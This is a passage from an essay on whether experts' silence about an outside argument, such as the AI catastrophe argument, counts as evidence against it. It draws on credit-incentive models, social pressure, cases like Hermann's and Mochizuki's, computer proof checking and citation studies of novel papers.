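for up to m workers, after which more workers make no difference. Suppose m is 30 for both methods in the earlier example. When all 100 chemists are using crystallography, a chemist who switches alone has only a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% if she stays. So she stays, as does everyone else, and the ambitious community does no better than the high-minded one. Eight chemists would gain by moving together, but seven would not. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. An argument that draws on several fields may need a critical mass too, because the first expert to work on it has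 few colleagues who can referee her papers or hire her students.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has found it, as chemists can by checking a proposed structure against their data. But nobody could check a forecast about machines that did not exist, so an early champion of the catastrophe argument could not know when, if ever, her colleagues would give her credit for it. Credit can be slow to come even for ordinary discoveries. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, an essay in the journal *eLife*, distinguishes between disclosing a finding and having the community validate it. Rewards such as grants and promotion follow validation, which often takes longest for the most novel discoveries.

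Experts may also leave a sound argument alone because most of the credit for it would go to someone else. Felipe Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues against Kitcher and Strevens that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because whoever comes second gets little or no credit. An expert who finds an outsider's argument sound is in much the same position as a scientist who repeats an experiment and gets the same result. The outsider already has priority, so the expert must improve the argument or find a new use for it to get much credit of her own.

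In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) raise a different doubt about the priority rule, based on how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016) uses an economic model to test whether the pursuit of credit increases effort and allocates it well, and reaches mixed conclusions.

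### A month spent on an outside argument

The people most likely to take up a strange argument are mavericks, whom Heesen defines as scientists who choose high-risk, high-reward projects. Founding or transforming a field earns more credit than anything else in science, so one might expect credit to attract enough scientists to such projects.

In Heesen's model, a scientist chooses how much impact to aim for (c) and how likely her project should be to succeed (p). Aiming higher on either slows her down, so these choices determine the rate at which she completes projects (λ). Her expected credit per unit of time is

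C = c × p × λ

Heesen proves that exactly one combination of impact and risk maximises a scientist's credit. That combination depends on how impact, safety and speed trade off for her, and he thinks this trade-off changes little over a career. In his example, one scientist does best with a 52% chance of success and an impact of 0.38, and the other with a 38% chance and an impact of 0.52. He sees no reason why the number of scientists suited to risky work should match the number that science needs, so credit would produce a good mix only by luck. Funders could give extra credit for high-impact work, but this would generally push every scientist towards risk, and it would mean abandoning the proportional credit that Strevens favours.

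The same formula can be used to estimate what an expert gives up by working on an argument from outside her field. In an invented example, a paper in her own field takes four months. A paper on the outside argument takes ten, because she must learn parts of two other subjects, but it would earn three times as much credit if it succeeded. If the argument is strong, she is more likely to produce a paper her colleagues will accept.

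| Project | Credit if it succeeds | Chance of success | Months | Expected credit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | 20 | 80% | 4 | 4.0 |
| Outside argument, if strong | 60 | 40% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Outside argument, if weak | 60 | 5% | 10 | 0.3 |

She does better with ordinary papers even if she is certain the argument is strong. If her colleagues are in the same position and care only about credit, they will all leave it alone whether it is strong or weak, so their silence will be no evidence either way.

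Now suppose that a successful paper on the argument would earn 120 units instead of 60. If the argument is strong, working on it now earns her 4.8 units a month, more than ordinary papers do. But she doesn't yet know whether it is strong, and finding out takes a month of reading, in which she could have earned 4 units. If it turns out to be strong, she will earn 48 units over the next ten months instead of 40, a gain of 8. The reading is therefore worthwhile only if she already thinks the argument is more likely to be strong than weak. An expert who gives it a 30% chance of being strong will sensibly leave it unread, even though she would gladly work on it if she knew it was strong.

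Competition gives her even more reason not to spend time on the argument. Heesen (2018) argues that the reward structure of science gives researchers an incentive to rush into print, and a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, warns that the race to publish first leads to worse research. If a rival is close behind, a researcher who spends a month reading may lose priority for her main project. But researchers also have motives besides credit, such as curiosity, and some will read the argument anyway. How many do is an empirical question that we can't answer with a model of credit.

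### Exploration and promotion

A researcher may also leave an unfamiliar idea alone because she would rather somebody else tested it. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) use computer simulations to challenge the presumption that scientists do best when institutions let them choose their own research. Their simulated scientists choose between the approach that looks best so far and alternatives that have to be tried before anyone can learn about them. Only the scientist who tries an unpopular approach risks a poor result, but the others learn from it too. Each therefore has a reason to let others take the risk, and together they explore too little. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that it would sometimes help to encourage unpopular, risky research.

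Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a researcher loses 10 units of credit by testing an idea, and that the result is worth 1 unit to each of the 50 people in her field, including her. The test would leave the field 40 units better off but the researcher 9 units worse off, so nobody carries it out.

Kitcher's chemists explore more readily than Kummerfeld and Zollman's scientists because whoever succeeds keeps the prize. Which model fits an argument depends on who benefits when someone evaluates it. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture gets most of the credit. By contrast, an expert who spends months establishing that an outsider's argument deserves attention mainly helps her colleagues, so she is closer to Kummerfeld and Zollman's scientists.

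Tenure decisions can keep a good idea out of a field even if some people are willing to work on it. George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, model a field with two paradigms, one of which describes reality better. Tenured scientists decide who else gets tenure, and they favour candidates who share their paradigm. Evidence works against this bias. Akerlof and Michaillat define "power" as the probability that unbiased judges would deny tenure to someone who holds the false paradigm. When power is low, the false paradigm may prevail, and the field can then start moving towards the better one only if power increases. They attribute low power to a lack of evidence or a reluctance to base tenure decisions on the available evidence.

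A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that a fifth of a field's tenured members and a fifth of its candidates hold the better paradigm. A randomly chosen member judges each candidate, approving 60% of those who share her paradigm and 40% of those who don't. Evidence then rules out 10% of the approved candidates who hold the false paradigm. As a result, 44% of the candidates with the better paradigm get tenure, compared with 50% of those with the false one, so the better paradigm's share among new members falls from 20% to 18%. If evidence ruled out 30% instead, its share would rise to 22%. Its share would also rise with the 10% figure if half of the members and candidates held it at the start. The false paradigm survives here because it is already popular and the evidence is too weak to overcome that advantage.

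A field can ignore an argument even if it contradicts none of the field's theories. If senior researchers don't regard work on the argument as part of their subject, they are unlikely to hire people who do that work, and few of the next generation will know the argument well. This happens more easily when evidence is weak. For years, a department could hire nobody to work on the catastrophe argument without risking an embarrassing experimental result.

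### Errors that nobody profits from correcting

Open competition may not overcome such biases. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox (1996) argue that economic theory gives reasons to expect competitive markets to satisfy consumers' preferences efficiently, but no general reason to expect them to favour truth. If readers prefer flattering stories to accurate ones, competition between publishers will give them better and cheaper flattering stories. More competition leads to more true beliefs only if people want truth enough to pay for it and can recognise it.

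The main consumers of a new research argument are editors, referees, funders and hiring committees. They probably care more about truth than most readers do, but they also want work that suits their journal or department and uses methods they know how to assess, so a sound argument may still be of no use to any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains why people who see an error may be unable to correct it. If a company's shares are too cheap, a trader who notices can profit by buying them, without anyone's permission, and her purchases help to raise the price. House prices can stay too high for much longer, because someone who thinks a house is overpriced has no easy way to bet against it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable but not efficient, because its prices are wrong and yet nobody can make money from the mistake.

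Institutions can go wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan harmed Japan's economy for years by keeping money too tight. Critics who saw the error could not profit by correcting it, and the officials in charge did not suffer from it. He adds that such errors also last because people who know better may be unable to prove it to those who decide, and because some systems improve only if many people change their behaviour at once. A researcher who thinks her field has wrongly ignored an argument faces all of these difficulties, and the colleagues who ignored it will referee any paper she writes about it.

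But this reasoning can excuse any ignored idea. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can truthfully say that physicists gain nothing by studying his plans and that journals refuse to review them, even though his machine won't work. Yudkowsky also benefits from a theory of why experts overlook good ideas, because he is one of the best-known advocates of the catastrophe argument.

If incentives would have led experts to ignore an argument whether it was strong or weak, their silence is not evidence that it is weak. The incentives are not evidence that it is strong either, so a reader should return to the credence she had before she considered the silence. For a surprising argument from an outsider, that credence may be very low. If one such argument in fifty is strong, she should start at 2% and go higher only by examining the argument itself or finding other evidence for it.

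An incentive-based explanation of experts' silence is more credible when it also predicts something else. If experts stay quiet to protect their careers, those with secure posts should take up the argument more often than those looking for jobs. If they stay away because the work earns no credit, more of them should take up the argument when funders begin to pay for the work, although funding would also attract some researchers to a weak argument.

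### Questions between fields and the meaning of neglect

Joshi points out that many important questions don't fall neatly within any specialism. A specialist who tries to settle such a question alone risks "epistemic trespassing", which means judging matters outside her expertise. Specialisms are also very narrow. Levy reports that in a later paper, *Expertise and Social Epistemic Warrant* (2025), Joshi describes experts as having expertise only within "sub-sub-fields" and having to trust others about everything else, much as laypeople do.

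As a result, a strong argument can look weak to everyone qualified to judge part of it. Suppose an argument has four independent premises, each from a different field. A specialist in each field is 95% sure of the premise she knows about and gives each of the other three 60%. She therefore gives all four together a probability of 0.95 × 0.6³, or about 21%. If the specialists pooled what they knew, they would give each premise 95% and all four together about 81%. Each has good reason to think the argument unpromising and say nothing, though none has made an error or is hiding anything. Correcting this would take someone whose job is to combine the four judgements, but universities mostly hire by discipline. Kitcher notes that the difficulty of retraining can also prevent scientists from spreading themselves well across fields.

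The neglect of a problem can therefore count for or against working on it. Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time, count neglect in a problem's favour because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities. In the first of Kitcher's formulas above, with k at 0.2, the first worker adds about 45 times as much to the chance of success as the twentieth. But a problem may also be neglected because others tried it and found nothing.

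Suppose a question is equally likely to be hopeless or fruitful, where a fruitful question has a 50% chance of being answered with unlimited effort. If nobody has tried, Kitcher's formula gives a new researcher a 4.5% chance of answering it. If ten people have tried, failed and left without publishing anything, the probability that the question is fruitful falls to 36% and her chance of answering it to 0.8%. In both cases she sees no published work and nobody working on the question, although her chance of answering it is nearly six times higher in the first. Under the S-shaped formula, in which a method needs a critical mass of researchers, the first person to work alone on an untried question has little chance of answering it even if it is fruitful.

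Someone assessing a neglected argument can find out more by asking researchers who would have been likely to try to develop it. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, but they often remember them. If several can explain where the argument failed, its neglect is some evidence that it is weak. If none of them can state its premises, they probably haven't tested it.

### Social pressure on experts

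In his earlier paper, on social pressure, Joshi shows how experts can agree for bad reasons even when all of them reason well. In his main example, three engineers look after a dam whose success matters greatly to local politicians. All three know that the materials are right and the structure is well designed. Each also knows a different reason to expect the dam to break: unusually heavy rain, a defective spillway or a poorly maintained outlet pipe. If all five facts carry equal weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, so she concludes that it will hold. But together they have three reasons to think it will break. They don't find this out because doubts about the dam are unwelcome and each keeps hers to herself.

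An outsider counting experts would see three in agreement. Joshi compares the mistake of relying on this count to drawing marbles from the top of a shaken jar. If eight of the ten marbles drawn are blue, that is good evidence that most of the marbles in the jar are blue, unless the red ones are heavier and have sunk to the bottom. Social pressure hides evidence in the same way.

Pressure also discourages people from looking for evidence. Joshi observes that if physicists had strongly disapproved of anyone who questioned Newton, potential Einsteins would have had less reason to start looking. On his account, people who learn of such pressure should become less confident of the view it protects, though usually not as much as if the missing evidence had come to light. Pressure against endorsing an argument likewise makes experts' silence weaker evidence against it.

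Joshi accepts that some pressure is useful, such as when researchers who lose opportunities over sloppy statistics are pushed to do better work. Pressure is harmful when it depends on a person's conclusion rather than the quality of her evidence. He imagines a dictatorship in which economists who reported bad news have disappeared. Its citizens should doubt the surviving economists' praise of the economy, but they can still trust the country's physicists about which materials conduct electricity. The two kinds of pressure are hard to tell apart in less extreme cases. As a rough guide, he suggests suspecting the harmful kind where a community is emotionally invested in the answer. AI researchers may be such a community, and some have described being reluctant to discuss the catastrophe argument.

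In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy argues that nobody could meet the 2025 paper's demand that experts publicly answer even poor objections. A layperson who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from an evasive one either, so watching experts respond would not give her the assurance that Joshi wants. For Levy, it matters whether the experts are reliable, including in how they respond to evidence, not whether a layperson can see that they are.

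This is a good answer to the demand for public rebuttals, but it does not answer the argument about social pressure. The dam engineers respond correctly to the evidence they have, and they are wrong because they never see the rest. Levy's defence covers experts whose opinions reflect the total evidence available to them, and social pressure can prevent that. Joshi similarly argues that when doctors tell people to disregard a small study linking a vaccine to autism, people should listen, provided that the doctors were free to share evidence on either side.

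The two philosophers therefore disagree less about experts' silence than their exchange suggests. Both can accept that an outsider may rely on that silence when experts have looked at the argument and could speak freely, but not when pressure has kept them from combining their evidence. Levy would add that the outsider can be justified in trusting a field without first checking which is the case, though she may not know whether her trust is justified when the argument is at the field's edge.

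## Arguments in mathematics and physics that specialists did not take up

Judging whether experts' silence about an argument was misleading requires knowing whether the argument was sound. In mathematics and theoretical physics, later work often makes this clear. Specialists ignored or set aside arguments by Grete Hermann, Kurt Heegner and Louis de Branges that were largely right, although scholars still dispute whether Hermann's criticism was fair. Few mathematicians read Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture either, but most of the field now thinks it fails.

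### Hermann's objection to von Neumann

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how probable each result of a measurement is. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about a particle that settle the result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out all such theories.

In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure both at once. Von Neumann's proof assumes that this would also hold for a group of particles with identical hidden variables. In such a group, each quantity would have the same value for every particle, and that value would be its average, so the values themselves would have to add up. An electron's spin shows that they can't. In suitable units, measuring the spin along a vertical or a horizontal axis always gives 1 or −1, so the two values add up to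 2, 0 or −2. But measuring the quantity that represents their sum in quantum mechanics always gives about 1.41 or −1.41.

Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that the proof was circular. As *Grete Hermann* (2008) explains, she pointed out that the proof is valid only if the assumption about sums is. In quantum mechanics, averages always add up over all the particles in an ordinary experiment, but the values need not add up for each particle. Assuming that they do excludes from the start the theories that the proof was meant to refute.

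John Bell made the same criticism of von Neumann's proof in 1966 without knowing of Grete Hermann's from 1935, according to Mermin and Schack's *Homer nodded* (2018). A theoretical physicist could have followed her objection at any time in those 31 years, since it takes less mathematics than the proof. But she had published it in a little-read philosophical journal, and von Neumann's reputation discouraged people from doubting him. *Logical foundations* (2021) quotes the physicist David Mermin, who writes that the proof had "beaten into submission" generations of graduate students who might have tried to construct hidden-variable theories. He wondered whether the people who appealed to it had ever studied it. Even after David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, most physicists did not look for the mistake in the proof.

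Physicists were very reliable about quantum mechanics in general, but by 1950 hardly any of them had considered Hermann's objection. An outsider who came across it that year and followed Levy's advice would have dismissed it, on the grounds that physicists would have dealt with it already if it were any good.

Philosophers of physics still disagree about whether the objection is fair. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misunderstood von Neumann, and Dennis Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, extends the charge to Hermann. On Dieks's reading, von Neumann claimed to exclude only those hidden variables that fit the framework in which quantum mechanics represents physical quantities, and Hermann's objection doesn't affect that result. Mermin and Schack reply that Hermann and Bell read von Neumann correctly, and that Bub and Dieks fail to make sense of the gap in his argument.

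This dispute is mainly about what von Neumann meant. Neither side thinks he ruled out every hidden-variable theory, so the lesson graduate students took from the proof was wrong on either reading. It was still partly right, because Bell later proved a theorem, without von Neumann's mistake, that rules out an important class of hidden-variable theories.

### Heegner and the tenth field

A whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way, but this is not true in every number system. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and is one when factorisation is always unique. Mathematicians had known since Gauss's time of nine systems with class number one that are based on the square root of a negative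 number −d, those with d equal to 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. The class number one problem is whether there is a tenth.

In 1952 Heegner published a proof in *Mathematische Zeitschrift*, a leading journal, that there isn't. Simple arguments deal with most values of d. For the rest, Heegner used modular functions, which are functions with an unusual amount of symmetry, to reduce the problem to finding the whole-number solutions of one equation:

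2X(X³ + 1) = Y²

The six solutions (X, Y) are (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). They correspond to the six known systems of this kind, from d = 3 to d = 163, so there are no others.

The alleged gap was in an earlier step. To reach the equation, Heegner needed to know that a particular value of a modular function satisfies a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients. He relied on Heinrich Weber's old algebra textbook for this, and critics believed that Weber had not proved everything Heegner needed. By 1952, few number theorists knew Weber's book well enough to settle the matter. Heegner, who died in 1965, was also in a poor position to press his case. He had worked as a radio engineer and schoolteacher and had no university post, and *On a question of H. A. Schwarz* (2019) reports that poverty and failing health left some of his other work unpublished.

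Alan Baker and Harold Stark solved the problem independently soon afterwards, and Stark used the same modular functions as Heegner. This gave specialists a reason to re-examine Heegner's proof. Baran (2008) writes in *A Modular Curve of Level 9 and the Class Number One Problem* that Stark and Max Deuring then each patched the "supposed gap". Stark's 1969 paper on the subject, published about 17 years after Heegner's proof, also put "gap" in quotation marks.

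The memoir *Alan Baker* (2020) says that some circles accepted Heegner's proof, that it was then more widely discounted, and that mathematicians finally recognised it as essentially correct. So at least some of the people who said nothing in its favour believed that it was wrong. Experts' silence normally counts most against an argument when they have quietly rejected it, but it counts for much less when they are repeating a verdict they have not checked. If ten number theorists each doubted Heegner's proof because they had heard that it had a gap, their doubts were no stronger evidence against it than the opinion of whoever first said so.

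### De Branges in Leningrad

In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach made a conjecture about functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value at two different points of the unit disc, the set of complex numbers less than 1 in size. He conjectured that the size of aₙ is never greater than n. By the early 1980s mathematicians had proved this only for the first few coefficients.

De Branges, a professor at Purdue University, claimed a complete proof of the Bieberbach conjecture in 1984. According to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*, he had proved a stronger conjecture by the Leningrad mathematician I. M. Milin, which implies Bieberbach's. He needed one inequality that Richard Askey and George Gasper had already proved for unrelated reasons.

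Specialists had reason to doubt the proof. De Branges had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, and this proof came at the end of a book-length manuscript with some minor mistakes. Few people had given it serious attention by the time he arranged to lecture on it in Leningrad. The lectures came about by luck, because he was already due to visit the Soviet Union from April to June 1984 under an exchange agreement, and Milin and his students were there to hear them.

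In the published paper, *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges thanks the Leningrad seminar for confirming the proof during his stay. Checking it therefore took a group of specialists part of three months, with de Branges there to answer questions. The specialists also made the proof much easier for others to check. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) report that three members of the seminar, including Milin, circulated a distilled version of the argument. FitzGerald and Pommerenke also give their own simplified proof in a few pages.

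Milin had more reason than almost anyone to spend time on the proof, because it settled his conjecture. For most specialists, reading a long manuscript by an author with a poor record was a bad use of several weeks, as in the model of time spent reading.

Their decision was reasonable, but it means their silence gave no evidence against the proof beyond de Branges's earlier mistakes. Suppose a mathematician who heard about the proof in March 1984 gave it a 10% chance of being right because of those mistakes. If she then lowered her estimate to 5% because none of her colleagues had endorsed it, and they hadn't read it because of the same mistakes, she would be counting those mistakes twice.

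### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11, or 330. But for 5 + 27 = 32, d is only 30. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than zero, however small, c is greater than d^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

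Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website in August 2012 that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The proof relied on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which used so many new terms and definitions that most readers could not follow even the outline. *ABC予想証明、異例の長期検証 数学者も「理解不能」* (2020), an article in the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, quoted Joseph Oesterlé, who had helped to propose the conjecture, as saying that he could not understand the papers. According to the article, about ten people in the world did understand them.

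Because Mochizuki had a good reputation, he received more attention than de Branges had. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published* (2020), many mathematicians believed the proof was sound and they only had to catch up with him. They held workshops in 2015 and 2016, which Mochizuki declined to attend, but they still did not understand the proof.

Cathy O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that whoever claims a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. This rule is sensible for people with little time, but where mathematicians follow it, their silence may show only that an author explained the argument badly.

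A better reason to count the bewilderment of Mochizuki's readers against his proof is that experts can usually recognise a powerful new idea long before they have checked the details, as an essay in *Inference* (2019) points out. Number theorists could tell that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was groundbreaking despite a mistake in it, and the novelty of Grigori Perelman's work on the Poincaré conjecture was clear before anyone had vetted it. Mochizuki's readers could not agree on whether his work contained such an idea. If strong proofs nearly always give expert readers something they can recognise and use, several years of failed attempts to find it are evidence of weakness. This applies only to the people who tried, not to the many who never opened the papers.

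In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German mathematicians, met Mochizuki to discuss the proof and then reported a gap in it. A simplified account of what it is supposed to show makes their objection easier to follow. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki describes the essential step as showing that a quantity called the height of an elliptic curve equals N times itself, up to a small error. If h is the height and E is the largest possible error, then

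N × h − h ≤ E, so h ≤ E ÷ (N − 1)

With N = 10 and E = 18, for example, the height could be at most 2. A limit of this kind on heights leads to the abc conjecture. But Mochizuki takes h and N × h from two different copies of a number system, so he has to compare them on a single scale, which he does in Corollary 3.12. Scholze and Stix argued that once the scales are matched consistently, the comparison no longer gives a useful limit. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory and that his proof had no gap.

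In 2020 a journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers. He was its editor-in-chief, but the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* reported that the proof had "finally been validated", but also that Scholze had not changed his view. An attentive newspaper reader in Japan could therefore have believed that experts had accepted the proof, while most specialists elsewhere believed that they had not. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote that mathematicians had lost interest after Scholze and Stix's report, and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still defended the proof. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, claims to have repaired the proof, according to *Controversial math proof divides experts in bitter academic dispute* (2025), but Mochizuki rejects the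 repair.

Experts' silence about Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture before 2018 was weak evidence against it, because few people had understood enough to judge. Scholze and Stix's report is much stronger evidence, since they studied the disputed step, published their reasons and gave Mochizuki the chance to reply. The silence since then adds little further evidence if most number theorists are relying on that report.

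### Checking the proof by computer

The dispute is still unresolved in 2026. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* (2026) reports that most of the field regards the conjecture as open and the theory as faulty, and that hardly any expert will now comment on it. Two groups are trying to settle it with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

One of them, Project LANA, is based at ZEN University in Japan. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five senior mathematicians and about seven junior ones, who have held workshops and retreats in four countries. The leaders include a colleague of Mochizuki's from his institute in Kyoto and two mathematicians who used Lean to verify a difficult theorem of Scholze's. The project has been running at full scale since September 2024. In July 2026 it published an interim report,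 which ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They did not know whether the proof had a gap or they had not understood it deeply enough, so the project suspended judgement.

Mochizuki leads the other effort. In his April 2026 report, he wrote that its Lean code was at an early, "skeletal" point in the first of five stages and not ready for release. He also says a vicious circle has kept people from reading his work, because they won't study the papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is correct, and they can't become confident without studying them. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it would apply equally to a long, obscure proof that was wrong.

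Proofs that somebody can write out in full now take far less effort to check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can verify every result she needs, so she relies on people she knows and journals she trusts. Heegner lacked the reputation and contacts to get past this bottleneck. The proof checker Lean lets a reader trust a proof without trusting its author. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026), an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean said the next day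 that it had checked the code and had full confidence in the proof.

But Lean can check only what someone has stated precisely, and after almost two years of full-scale work Project LANA had not been able to state the disputed step precisely. Lean is even less useful for an argument like the catastrophe argument, because a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises but not that the premises about future AI systems are true.

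### The arguments that nobody remembers

These four arguments are well known because something made specialists look at them. Bell repeated Hermann's objection, Stark solved Heegner's problem by similar means, de Branges had already planned a trip to Leningrad, and Mochizuki was already famous. Most ignored arguments never get a second look, and nobody writes the history of the bad ones. Number theorists have long received letters from amateurs claiming proofs of famous theorems. Nearly all of these proofs are wrong, and nobody remembers the mathematicians who rightly left them unread. De Branges himself later announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians did not accept, but people tell the story of his 1984 proof much more often.

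A collection of famous cases therefore can't show how often an ignored argument is sound. Suppose that specialists in some field ignored 1,000 arguments over a century, and that historians now know of four that were sound. That could happen if only five were sound and later researchers rediscovered nearly all of them, or if 400 were sound and later researchers rediscovered one in a hundred. Someone who took the specialists' silence as a sign of weakness would have been right 99.5% of the time in the first case, but only 60% of the time in the second.

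The missing cases also bias the record in both directions. Bad arguments that experts ignored disappear from it, so experts' silence looks like a less reliable sign of a weak argument than it was. Sound arguments also disappear if nobody rediscovers them, which makes silence look more reliable. If nobody had found another solution to the class number one problem, mathematicians might still believe that Heegner's proof had a serious gap.

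We can't estimate from famous cases how much more likely specialists are to be silent about a weak argument than about a strong one. The cases of Hermann, Heegner and de Branges show only that specialists are sometimes silent about strong arguments. Citation records are a better source for how often this happens, because they include papers that nobody ever vindicated.

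## Citation and grant records of new and cross-disciplinary work

Most studies of large publication databases measure attention by counting citations. A citation is only a rough sign of uptake, because people also cite papers they reject or have barely read.

### Papers that combine distant sources

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 research articles published in 2001, from every discipline in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They looked for reference lists containing two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common. A paper's score is

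novelty = the sum, over all new pairs, of (1 − s)

where s is the similarity of the two journals, which is high if earlier papers cited both of them alongside the same other journals. In an example based on their illustration, earlier papers cited journal A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. Then

s = (3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) ÷ (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 0.81

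so the pair adds only 0.19 to the score. Two journals with no such neighbours in common would add 1.

Only 11% of papers had a new pair. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel and the others with a new pair moderately novel. They then compared each group's odds of being among the most cited 1% of papers in their field with those of papers that had no new pair, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of reference list.

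| Years of citations counted | Odds for highly novel papers | Odds for moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 10 | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Specialists were slower than researchers in other fields to cite highly novel papers from their own field. For the first seven years, these papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their own field, and they never became clearly more likely to be. Their later success came from other fields. After 15 years, their odds of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields were 95% higher than those of ordinary papers. An outsider who wants to know whether researchers have taken up a new combination of ideas should therefore look beyond the field it came from.

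The effect is modest, however. If 1% of ordinary papers reach the top 1% by citations, about 1.6% of highly novel ones do. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds than ordinary ones of ending up among the least cited tenth rather than in the middle.

Wang and colleagues had no independent measure of quality. They argue that lower quality would explain novel papers' slow start but not their later success. More seriously, their main measure ignores any new pair that no other paper used within the next three years. They wanted to exclude trivial combinations, but the rule also excludes ideas that nobody followed up, which matter most for judging whether experts' silence is evidence of a weak argument. They report similar results without the rule. Several of their findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, which the database covers less well.

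### Papers that wait for decades

Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22.4 million papers for "Sleeping Beauties", which receive few citations for years and then suddenly receive many. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far it fell below the line in each year:

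B = the sum, over the years t up to the best year, of (line(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t))

where c(t) is the number of citations in year t. If nobody cites a paper until 20 years after publication, when 20 people do, it scores 190. If its citations instead grow by one a year to the same peak, it scores 0.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of citation delays, with no gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Earlier researchers had treated Sleeping Beauties as rare exceptions. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%. A paper with no citations for ten years and seven in the eleventh scores 35.

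The longest delays in their list are close to a century. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data rose sharply only in 2002, and those of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics only in 1994. But experts may know an idea well even when they rarely cite the paper that introduced it. Niels Bohr replied to the Einstein paper within months, and statisticians used principal component analysis, the technique in Pearson's paper, for decades before 2002, often without citing him.

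Other papers near the top of the list are recipes or formulas that few people needed at first. Hummers and Offeman described a way of making graphite oxide in 1958, and citations to their paper rose sharply in 2007, after graphene had become a major subject of research. Chemists had not misjudged the recipe before then, so including papers like this one makes the list exaggerate how long experts take to recognise good ideas.

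The study by Ke and colleagues is better evidence of who eventually takes such papers up. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, a far higher share than was usual for other papers. Ke and colleagues count disciplines by journal category, so some of these other disciplines may be neighbouring branches of chemistry or physics. Still, their result fits the finding that highly novel papers succeed mainly outside their own fields.

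The study excludes papers that nobody had cited, about 13 million of the 35 million in the database. Some were too recent to have found readers. Nobody knows how many of the others were sound, so we can't use the study to estimate how often neglected papers deserved to be ignored.

A long period with few or no citations may not show that a paper is weak. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls his earlier finding that the chance of a paper awakening from a "deep sleep", a period in which it is hardly cited, falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. This could be because researchers find the good papers and leave the bad ones behind, or because they seldom look at old papers, good or bad.

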